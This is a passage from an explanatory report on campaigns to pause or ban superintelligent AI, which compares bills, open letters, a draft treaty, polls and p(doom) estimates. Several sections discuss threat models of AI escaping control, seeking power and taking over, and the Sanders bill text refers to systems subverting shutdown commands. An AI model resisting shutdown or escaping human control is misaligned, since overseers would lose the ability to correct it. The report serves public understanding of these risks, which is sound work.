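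The bill is unlikely to pass. Sobel introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP without a government post make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills rarely succeed without government support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers refused to back this one but were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. The letter to Burnham three days later, signed by 15 former ministers among others, did not change the government's position.

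The Commons was due to consider the bill again on 13 November. MPs probably did not debate it that day, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate scheduled for 19 November as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who signed ControlAI's statement, planned to ask the government for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", binding rules for the most powerful systems and an effort to reach international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

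## What do the open letters and treaty proposals ask for?

The Future of Life Institute organised an open letter in March 2023, from which PauseAI took its name, and a statement in October 2025, whose signatories include Des Browne. Both texts contain conditions under which development could go ahead. Tens of thousands of people have signed each, including many who belong to no campaign group.

### The letter of March 2023

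The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It stated no condition for ending the pause, but it said people should develop powerful AI in general only once they are "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable".

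Requiring that risks be manageable allows some danger, as long as it stays within limits. The word "manageable" fits extinction poorly because nobody would survive to manage it. Applied to extinction, it can only mean that the probability is low enough to be acceptable, and the signatories did not specify what probability that would be.

The confidence must be "well justified" and increase with the size of a system's potential effects. A developer might need a few tests for a translation program but years of evidence for a system that could take over a country. Someone who thought extinction infinitely bad could argue that this standard requires certainty, but nothing else in the letter supports that reading.

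The signatories also wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the pause writing safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard for criminal convictions, and it falls short of certainty. As precedent, a footnote cites the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whose principles say that AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". The OECD's phrase concerns the size of the danger, whereas reasonable doubt concerns the strength of the evidence. A developer could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system had a 1% chance of killing everyone, and most people would still call that risk unreasonable.

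The letter does not use the word "extinction". The signatories came closest when they asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They also made a version of the consent argument, that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The October 2025 text is much shorter. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions hold. There must be a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), a repost of the original press release. The Center for AI Safety's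 *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The number of signatories has since passed 134,000.

The Statement's scientific condition allows some risk, because scientists can agree that something is safe without thinking it is free of risk, as doctors do with general anaesthesia, which sometimes kills. The condition is stricter in one respect than PauseAI's wording, which would end the pause once people *know how* to build frontier AI safely. The Statement requires scientists to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, so they would also have to trust the developers not to cut corners.

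Control is required in addition to safety. A superintelligence that treated people well without obeying them would arguably be safe but not controllable.

Public buy-in depends on more than the size of the risk. Voters might accept a 1% chance of extinction in return for a cure for cancer, or reject a harmless machine because it would take their jobs. Under the consent argument, a vote alone could authorise a very dangerous system, but the Statement also requires scientists to agree.

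The phrase "not lifted before" means that both conditions must be met before the prohibition is lifted, but it does not commit signatories to lifting it once they are met. A supporter of a permanent ban could therefore sign without contradiction.

The Statement does not specify which scientists count, how many of them must agree, or what probability of disaster would still be "safe". It also does not define strong buy-in, which could mean a majority in one country's opinion polls or a worldwide referendum. Its preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release says "most".

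### How much risk would the signatories accept?

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz signed the Statement and explained why in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He wants nobody to build superintelligence until there is very little risk that everyone will die or that people will lose control over the future. He would accept a risk that is "Not zero, but far lower than it is now". He doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He writes that people can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other things, since "there are big costs to not building it".

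This sets a risk threshold but doesn't give a number for it. Mowshowitz reads the Statement as forbidding only actions with a "substantial chance" of directly creating a superintelligence, so he would also tolerate some chance of creating one by accident.

The views of the Statement's organisers are better evidence of what it was meant to require than those of Mowshowitz, who did not write it. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, defended it the following month in a debate published by Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He compared superintelligence to medicines, cars and aeroplanes, whose makers must satisfy independent experts that a product is "safe enough" and that its benefits outweigh its harms. He also pointed to nuclear reactors, whose designers must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below a stated limit. Weighing benefits against harms is incompatible with zero tolerance.

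In the press release, Stuart Russell similarly described the Statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Other signatories were stricter. The actor Stephen Fry said that a superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could not understand or control. If so, no developer could meet the scientific condition. Bengio wants scientists to find out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Taken literally, that standard allows no risk, but Bengio also co-wrote the 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI, which lets society choose a risk limit above zero.

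### Dean Ball's objections

Tegmark's opponent in the debate was Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He raised four main problems with a ban:

- **Definition.** A law would have to define superintelligence, and Ball thinks any definition would catch systems that people want. He expects that by about 2030 an AI will have largely solved mathematics and will beat every human at coding and legal reasoning, without threatening to take over the world.
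- **Proof.** Aviation regulators do not ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. They ask for positive evidence, for example that the turbine blades meet a technical standard. Ball doesn't know what the equivalent evidence would be for an AI that can do almost anything.
- **Research.** To find out whether a superintelligence is safe, researchers would have to build at least large parts of one. Under a ban only an approved group could do so, and that group might become a monopoly or a "global governmental cartel".
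- **Scope.** Once a regulator could block AI for being dangerous, threatened professions would press it to block AI that was merely disruptive.

Tegmark replied that a law need not define superintelligence. It could list outcomes that society will not accept, such as the overthrow of the government or help for terrorists making biological weapons, and require companies to show that their systems would not cause them. He agreed with Ball about aviation and said regulators should ask for measurable results, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure.

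Tegmark came closest to an answer on research when he compared it with dangerous work on viruses, which scientists may do only in special laboratories and with prior approval. That would still leave research to a restricted group of the kind Ball fears, but many laboratories can hold such approval, so it need not be a monopoly. Tegmark partly addressed the worry about scope by saying he would be happy to begin with a single test, a quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the US government. Ball had said he would not be much concerned if the Supreme Court voted publicly on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he would not support such a law.

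Other replies collected by Mowshowitz addressed the Statement's vagueness. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can declare a shared goal before they agree on a plan. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which campaigners opposed before anyone had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour was far easier to restrict. In the debate, Tegmark said the Statement was deliberately vague because public agreement would create the political will for experts to work out the details.

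Ball also wrote that he would have kept quiet if the Statement had said only that "we shouldn't do this ever". The idea of "until proven safe" troubled him. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had assumed that the conditions were there to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would really have stayed silent. But unlike a simple "never", which can remain a moral declaration, a condition needs somebody to judge whether developers have met it and to decide who may do the research in the meantime.

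The two debaters disagree most about the size of the danger. Ball puts the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people at around 1 in 10,000. Even at that estimate, a rule limiting the risk to one in a million would forbid superintelligence. Ball rejects a ban because he weighs the risk against the harm a ban could do, including lost scientific progress and a greater danger of tyranny by whoever controlled the technology.

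### What the 64% agreed to

Along with the Statement, the Institute published a poll and announced that 64% of Americans agreed. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, describes an online survey of 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and read that its supporters promise enormous benefits while its critics warn of extreme risks. They also answered similar questions about "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled professionals.

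The answer options separated "never" from "not until it is safe". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported the split in responses for superhuman AI, and disclosed that the Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher. The Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported the split for expert-level AI.

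| How should it be developed? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| Answers that the pollster classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | About 12% | About 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

The 64% is the sum of the top two answers for superhuman AI. It is a fair measure of how many people oppose building such a system now, but only 34% chose an answer that resembles the Statement, and that answer mentions neither a scientific consensus nor public buy-in. The Institute's poll page says the 64% includes people who answered "never". Its press release doesn't mention them and reports 64% support for waiting until there is "scientific agreement" on safety. A separate question, on an "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe, also got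 64%.

Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" is even looser. The 95% is everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", including the roughly 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes.

Respondents who answered "never" did not necessarily have zero tolerance for extinction risk. The published results include no question about how small a risk would be acceptable, and respondents had other reasons to oppose superhuman AI. About 66% called potential extinction a good reason not to develop it, and 65% said the same about the concentration of power in whoever created it.

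The poll also suggests that the Statement's second condition could be hard to satisfy. If the 30% never changed their minds, support could not rise above 70%, which would fall short if "strong" buy-in meant three-quarters of the public.

### A draft treaty

A month after the Statement, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a detailed plan for a worldwide halt. Their colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had just written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI would kill everyone. This claim is narrower than the book's title suggests, because better techniques and a deeper understanding could still produce a superintelligence that does not.

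The case for the draft treaty does not depend on the book being right. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and argue that even "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable."

They support this by comparing AI with other industries. Societies routinely take strict precautions against dangers, such as nuclear accidents, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. If AI carries a 10% chance of eight billion deaths, a danger that much smaller is roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing 4,000 people. Governments regulate dangers of that size strictly but still let reactors run. The comparison is therefore a good argument that 10% is far too high, but it doesn't support the idea that every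 risk is intolerable.

The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence while letting people go on using today's AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would:

- prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOPs;
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOPs;
- ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect;
- locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check what their owners use them for.

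The treaty's upper limit on training is 10^24 FLOPs, a tenth of the limit PauseAI and Stop AI chose. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting it too high could be disastrous. Developers could still train models below 10^22 FLOPs without asking anyone, a risk the treaty's designers presumably consider small enough to accept.

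They expect the halt to last "potentially decades", but describe its end in several ways. In their abstract, it lasts until AI development "can proceed without these risks", which read literally would mean no risk at all. Elsewhere, it lasts until people can develop superintelligence safely, until "catastrophic risks are mitigated", or until the critical problems of alignment are solved. Most of these conditions allow some risk to remain.

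Scher and colleagues propose no test or probability that would settle when to resume. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and the limits on training could change after it took effect. In practice, two governments could decide how much risk the world should accept. Unlike the Statement, the plan does not require public buy-in.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some new opportunities for authoritarian government. They consider it worthwhile because they think racing to build superintelligence would be more dangerous. They also say that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, so their case depends on how large the present risk is.

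### Keep the Future Human

Eight months before the draft treaty, Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's co-founder and executive director, had proposed an earlier stopping point. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls on governments to "close the gates" to AGI as well as superintelligence. He defines AGI as a system whose autonomy, generality and intelligence all match or exceed the top human level. Developers could still build "Tool AI", which might be superhuman in one or two of these respects but not all three.

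To enforce this, governments would cap the computing power companies use to train and run AI. Companies whose systems combined the three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had taken every care. Regulators would demand "extensive safety and controllability guarantees" before development of the most dangerous systems began. Less powerful systems would face lighter rules, because Aguirre thinks people can govern their risks like those of other powerful technologies.

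Unlike the MIRI researchers, Aguirre bases much of his case on dangers that would remain even if the alignment problem were solved. He argues that superhuman AI could leave most people without work or influence, concentrate power in a few companies and provoke wars between states that feared falling behind. He would therefore have reason to prevent its development even if there were no risk of extinction.

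Yet Aguirre writes that humanity "may eventually choose" to build more powerful systems once it has the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely, and that humanity as a whole should make that choice. This resembles the two conditions that the Statement set seven months later, but the Statement also requires scientists to agree that superintelligence is controllable. Aguirre calls superhuman AI "inherently uncontrollable", and the later systems he imagines are less like tools than like "wise and powerful benefactors". A superintelligence of that kind might be safe, but scientists could hardly agree that it was controllable, so the Statement, which Aguirre's own organisation launched, would keep it prohibited.

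### The American bill

In a March 2026 draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, US Senator Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted the Institute's 2023 letter and its Statement, including the Statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition. By September, Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence without such conditions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

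Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" other advanced AI, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. The pause would end once a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

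The pause could therefore end once officials finished their work, even if scientists had not solved alignment. The rules are meant to ensure "safe and secure" development, but the agency would decide what that meant. It could adopt a threshold of one in a million, or a stricter or looser one, and the sponsors' summary gives no figure.

The permanent ban would cover a very wide range of AI systems. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban would therefore apply to AGI. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. If courts read the definition broadly, many of the models that companies hoped to resume building after the pause would be permanently banned.

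Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the ban would reach even further because, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The sponsors' texts are inconsistent on this point. In the press release of 3 September, the ban covers systems with dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands", but in the summary, the agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, which suggests that developers could keep the rest of the system.

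Anyone who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Like ControlAI's British bill, the American bill has no stated exception for a superintelligence that its developers have shown to be safe. Not all of its supporters think of the ban as permanent. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill, told Cappelletti that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

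Sanders gives reasons that concern the present. In September he said that companies were losing control of their systems, and that the public, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", must determine humanity's future. He came closer to a general rule in a December Senate speech, when he conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). That reasoning could apply to a risk of any size, so it is a poor guide to how small a risk he would accept.

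The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. According to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), Sanders plans to try again in January 2027, when he will have a Senate majority behind him.

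## Which probabilities do campaigners cite, and which would they accept?

The bills, treaties and open letters don't specify an acceptable probability of extinction. Campaigners cite many probabilities, but nearly always as evidence that the danger is too high today. Only a few people in or around the campaigns have named a figure they would accept.

### The surveys behind 14%, 19% and 30%

According to PauseAI's FAQ, AI researchers put the chance of very bad outcomes from superintelligence at 14% on average, with a median of 5%. Researchers who specialise in AI safety put it at 30% on average. Stop AI gave a figure of 19% in its July 2025 press release.

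The 14% and the 19% probably both come from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The main question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

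Other respondents saw one of two variants. The first added a 100-year limit and had a mean answer of 14.4% and a median of 5%, which fits PauseAI's numbers. The second asked about a disaster caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. It had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, and the mean fits Stop AI's number. PauseAI's 14% could also come from the 2022 edition of the survey, which had 738 respondents and, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), nearly identical questions.

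The 30% matches a result from a much smaller survey in 2021. Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied, as he reported in *Existential risk from AI survey results*. On one question, their mean estimate was a 30% chance that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had done too little technical safety research. The question did not mention extinction, so a future in which everyone survived but AI made all the important decisions could count.

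| Figure | Cited by | Probable source | What the question covered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | PauseAI | AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| 19% | Stop AI | AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| 30% | PauseAI | Bensinger, 2021 | A drastically worse future because of too little safety research | 20% |

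The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 52%, the median is 5% but the mean is 16%. The median is a typical researcher's answer. The mean is more useful to someone who doesn't know which researcher to believe, because it is the chance of disaster if you pick a researcher at random and trust their estimate.

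Campaigners sometimes omit these details. Stop AI cites its 19% as the risk of extinction, although respondents could also count a permanent loss of human power that left everyone alive. In its aeroplane comparison, PauseAI says the engineers "think there's a 14% chance of crashing", but at least half of the researchers they represent answered 5% or less. PauseAI also writes that 86% of researchers consider alignment a real and important problem. Grace and colleagues found that 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, so the 86% probably includes many who thought it only moderately important.

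Scher and colleagues are more careful in MIRI's draft treaty. They write that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. They keep that condition and report how many researchers were worried instead of relying on a mean. In the journal version of the survey paper, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart put this share at 38% to 51%, depending on the wording of the question.

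### Who answered, and what has changed

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a prominent AI researcher, declined because he disliked how the questions framed the subject, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many others who doubted the danger also declined, the results would be too high. For example, if researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as their colleagues, the 38% of respondents who gave such estimates would correspond to only about 17% of the field. Nobody knows the real ratio, and researchers who put the risk lower could have been more likely to reply.

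PauseAI acknowledges a related problem in its FAQ. Safety researchers may have chosen their field because they already feared AI, while other AI researchers may have chosen theirs because they expected it to do good. The effect of this self-selection can be large. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question with a mean of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure.

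When researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them, only 3% were most worried about an existential threat, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, because somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 5% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. But that survey's mean of 14% doesn't imply that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

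AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. The median among 1,580 researchers was 10%, double the 2023 figure, according to Globaia's *How It Could Go*. PauseAI's 5% figure is out of date, and PauseAI could strengthen its case by citing the newer one. Some of the increase may be due to differences in who replied, since the second survey had little more than half as many respondents as the first. Safety specialists remain more pessimistic, with 59 participants at a February 2026 summit for leaders in their field giving a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

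Much lower estimates come from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Its *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and its AI experts put it at 3%. To compare these with ordinary safety rules, Globaia converts a probability *P* over 75 years into a constant yearly risk *p*:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/75)

The superforecasters' estimate works out to about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the experts' to about 1 in 2,500. The experts' figure is four times the limit for a single existing dam, which is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the disaster would kill everyone instead of only the people downstream. A campaigner could therefore accept the tournament's estimates, which are far below 14%, and still argue that the present risk is too high.

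### How people arrive at a p(doom)

People who work on AI often call their estimate of the danger their *p(doom)*. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* ranks the estimates of well-known people. Roman Yampolskiy is at the top, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out, is near the bottom. PauseAI warns that people mean different things by "doom". It can mean extinction, a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, or social collapse after a cyberattack. Many of the estimates also have no date.

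An estimate can depend more on how catastrophe is defined than on anything else. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* reproduces an old breakdown by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in which the AI catastrophes add up to about 25%. A rogue AI taking sole control of the world accounts for 13 percentage points, and a group of people doing so with AI's help accounts for four. Another seven come from futures in which AI broadly shares human values but people mistreat animals or digital minds on an enormous scale. The scenarios in which AI causes human extinction add up to only 1.2%.

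Even people who use the same definition and the same method can disagree widely. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of AI permanently disempowering humanity by 2070. He gave a probability to each of six steps, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build it (80%).
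3. It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems seek power and do great damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

"Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, multiplies the probabilities of six premises to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used the same model with his own probabilities and got 77%.

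These estimates became front-page news in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such a number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Hubinger's figure is indeed a judgement rather than a measurement, but a lack of data doesn't show that the risk is small. Shendruk also misreported his deadline as 2030 instead of a decade, which shows how easily a p(doom) estimate can lose the details needed to interpret it.

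The entry for Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, needs similar care. His estimate is 40%, and according to a note, the other 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". If "largely" means more than half, he sees a better than 30% chance that a pause saves humanity. Excluding that outcome leaves a total of less than 70%, so his estimate without a pause would be at least 57% (40 divided by 70).

### Russian roulette, sharks and a dangerous aeroplane

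PauseAI places familiar dangers among the names on its list. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a one-in-six chance of death, comes just below Dario Amodei, and ten pulls come just below Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the player spins the cylinder before each pull, the chance of dying within ten pulls is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. A year of weekly BASE jumping (parachuting from cliffs and buildings) comes just above the superforecasters. The yearly risk of a shark attack is at the bottom.

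These comparisons make abstract percentages easier to grasp and support the argument that the present risk is too high, but they don't support zero tolerance. The list includes Russian roulette, which sensible people refuse, and shark attacks, a risk that millions of people accept every summer when they swim in the sea.

PauseAI's FAQ uses a test flight with a 14% chance of crashing in the same way, and adds that "we're all boarding the AI plane". A similar analogy spread after Hubinger's remark. In the version in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Boeing's head of safety announces before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

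Both versions leave out what passengers might gain from the flight. Nobody needs to take a test flight, so even a small risk isn't worth taking. A patient who would otherwise die might accept an operation with a 14% risk of death, and people who expect AI to cure diseases may think humanity is more like that patient. The comparison shows that 14% is far too high a risk for a trip with little benefit, but it doesn't show how much risk a great benefit could justify.

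PauseAI ends its list of estimates with the consent argument, which is meant to persuade people whatever their estimate. "However high your p(doom) is," it tells readers, they probably agree that society should not let AI companies "gamble with our future".

Two changes to the aeroplane story show that the size of the risk and the lack of consent are separate objections. Suppose the engineers reduced the risk of a crash from 14% to one in ten million. Most people would willingly board, but a passenger forced on to the plane could still object. Now suppose the risk stayed at 14% and the airline took only volunteers who knew the odds. The flight would be as dangerous as before, but nobody would be forced to take the risk. BASE jumpers also choose a risk they know about, so they are an odd comparison for a technology that exposes everyone.

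Someone who shares LeCun's estimate has no reason to be persuaded by the comparison to Russian roulette, but could still resent a company for making the decision alone. Read literally, PauseAI's closing line therefore applies to risks of any size and comes close to zero tolerance. But the line is a short invitation to join a campaign, and the word "gamble" suggests a real chance of losing.

### One in 10,000 for each new model

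In May 2024, days before PauseAI protests in eight cities, Joseph Miller of PauseAI published an essay in favour of protesting. When a reader asked what level of risk would be low enough to end a pause, Miller answered that he would accept about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model, given the benefits of AI. He guessed that GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, carried roughly that risk, so he would have been content to see it released and development paused afterwards.

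This is the clearest numerical threshold that anyone from PauseAI has stated. It is more permissive than the safety guarantee in the group's proposed treaty, which would have stopped GPT-5, the model Miller was willing to accept. He still thought GPT-5 was more likely to kill him than a plane crash or a brain tumour, and he saw it as a sign of failure that companies were taking such gambles at all.

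Miller reached his answer by weighing AI against other threats to humanity. He used estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. On those figures, a model with a 1-in-10,000 risk would offset its own risk if it cut the danger from pandemics by 0.3%, from 3.333% to 3.323%. Miller would have accepted more risk if somebody had a concrete plan for using AI to reduce such dangers, but he thought AI was more likely to increase them before it reduced them. He also thought that curing ageing was worth some risk.

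One reader called Miller's answer "wild" because it meant 800,000 expected deaths, even without counting people not yet born. Another defended Miller, pointing out that any comparison between threats to all of humanity involves enormous numbers of lives. If GPT-5 prevented more than 800,000 expected deaths from pandemics, refusing to release it would also lead to deaths.

A third reader argued that 800,000 was too low because an AI capable of killing everyone might also cause smaller disasters. He assumed that deaths from AI follow the same statistical pattern as deaths in wars, a *Pareto distribution*, in which very large disasters are rare but not negligible. The probability of at least *x* deaths is then (*m*/*x*)^1.6, where *m* is the smallest possible number of deaths. If the probability of eight billion deaths is 1 in 10,000, *m* is about 25 million and the average is about 67 million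 deaths.

He was right to count smaller disasters, but his total is much too high. His formula implies that releasing GPT-5 would certainly kill at least 25 million people, which nobody in the discussion believed. A better model would assign a large probability to no deaths.

Miller's limit applies to each model, so the total depends on how many models companies build. If ten models each carry an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one causes extinction is:

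1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

That risk amounts to eight million expected deaths and is as large as Ord's estimate for nuclear war. After 100 models, the total risk would be about 1%. Miller wrote that AI might need several more generations to help with climate change or nuclear war, and that by then the added risk would begin to cancel out the gain.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses the same arithmetic to argue for safety research. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million, so the work would be worth doing. Anyone persuaded by this should want a very good reason before adding 0.1% to the risk.

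Miller said he was not speaking for PauseAI. He wrote that the group has no single point of view and doesn't require participants to hold particular beliefs. He expected its main organisers to agree that GPT-5 was very unlikely to end the world, but he wasn't sure whether they would consider the risk acceptable.

Others in the discussion gave different figures. One put the risk from GPT-5 at about 1%, including the chance of passing a point of no return, and called that unacceptably high. Since 1% is a hundred times Miller's threshold, the two may have agreed about how much risk to accept, though they disagreed about how dangerous GPT-5 was. A third participant, who had joined a protest against Meta but doubted the case for pausing, would support a pause only if the chance of doom was above one in three. He added that the level of risk mattered less than whether a pause would reduce it.

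### A poll, and an objection to naming any number

A later poll on the same forum asked directly for the lowest p(doom) at which it would be unacceptable to develop AGI. The median answer was 1%, but only five to seven people replied, so the result is almost no evidence of what campaigners in general think. The organiser chose 80%, partly because their idea of doom included futures in which a benevolent AI took control and people lived well.

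One commenter rejected the question, arguing that asking for an acceptable p(doom) is like asking how many people you are willing to kill on average, and that a million and a billion are both monstrous answers. A risk of 1 in 10,000 amounts to nearly a million expected deaths, so he would presumably have condemned Miller's threshold as well. His position is closer to zero tolerance than anything Miller or his readers wrote.

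But the commenter also said that nobody may *unilaterally* decide to roll the dice. The organiser asked whether it would be all right for the United Nations to vote for AGI, even with a 33% chance of doom. If so, the commenter's objection was about consent. If not, the size of the risk matters to him after all, and he needs some way to decide which risks are too large. The organiser also pointed out that billions of people will die in the coming decades from causes that AGI might prevent, and an argument based on expected deaths has to count them too.

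### Acceptable levels without a number

Other supporters of a halt refer to an acceptable level of risk without saying what it is. David Krueger is an AI researcher who founded and runs Evitable, a non-profit that aims to help society confront the risks of AI. In an essay, Krueger (2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, because other measures might reduce the risk of extinction "but not to an acceptable level". He thinks extinction could be more likely than not, so nearly any threshold would lead him to the same conclusion. His phrase still implies that some level would be acceptable, as do Remmelt Ellen's "tiny" threshold and Zvi Mowshowitz's "Not zero".

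Max Tegmark came closer to naming an acceptable probability in 2025, when he urged AI companies to calculate their risk, as the Manhattan Project's physicists did before the first nuclear test. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. Newspapers often misreport this as one in three million. Tegmark and three of his students proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant" for superintelligence, the probability that it escapes human control, which Tegmark himself put at around 90%.

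Compton's limit would be a strict standard for AI. At today's population it corresponds to 24,000 expected deaths, compared with 800,000 for Miller's. But the limit is above zero. Tegmark is therefore criticizing companies that proceed without calculating the risk, or despite a terrible result, and his comparison implies that they could have continued if the calculated risk had been low enough.

### What the public believes

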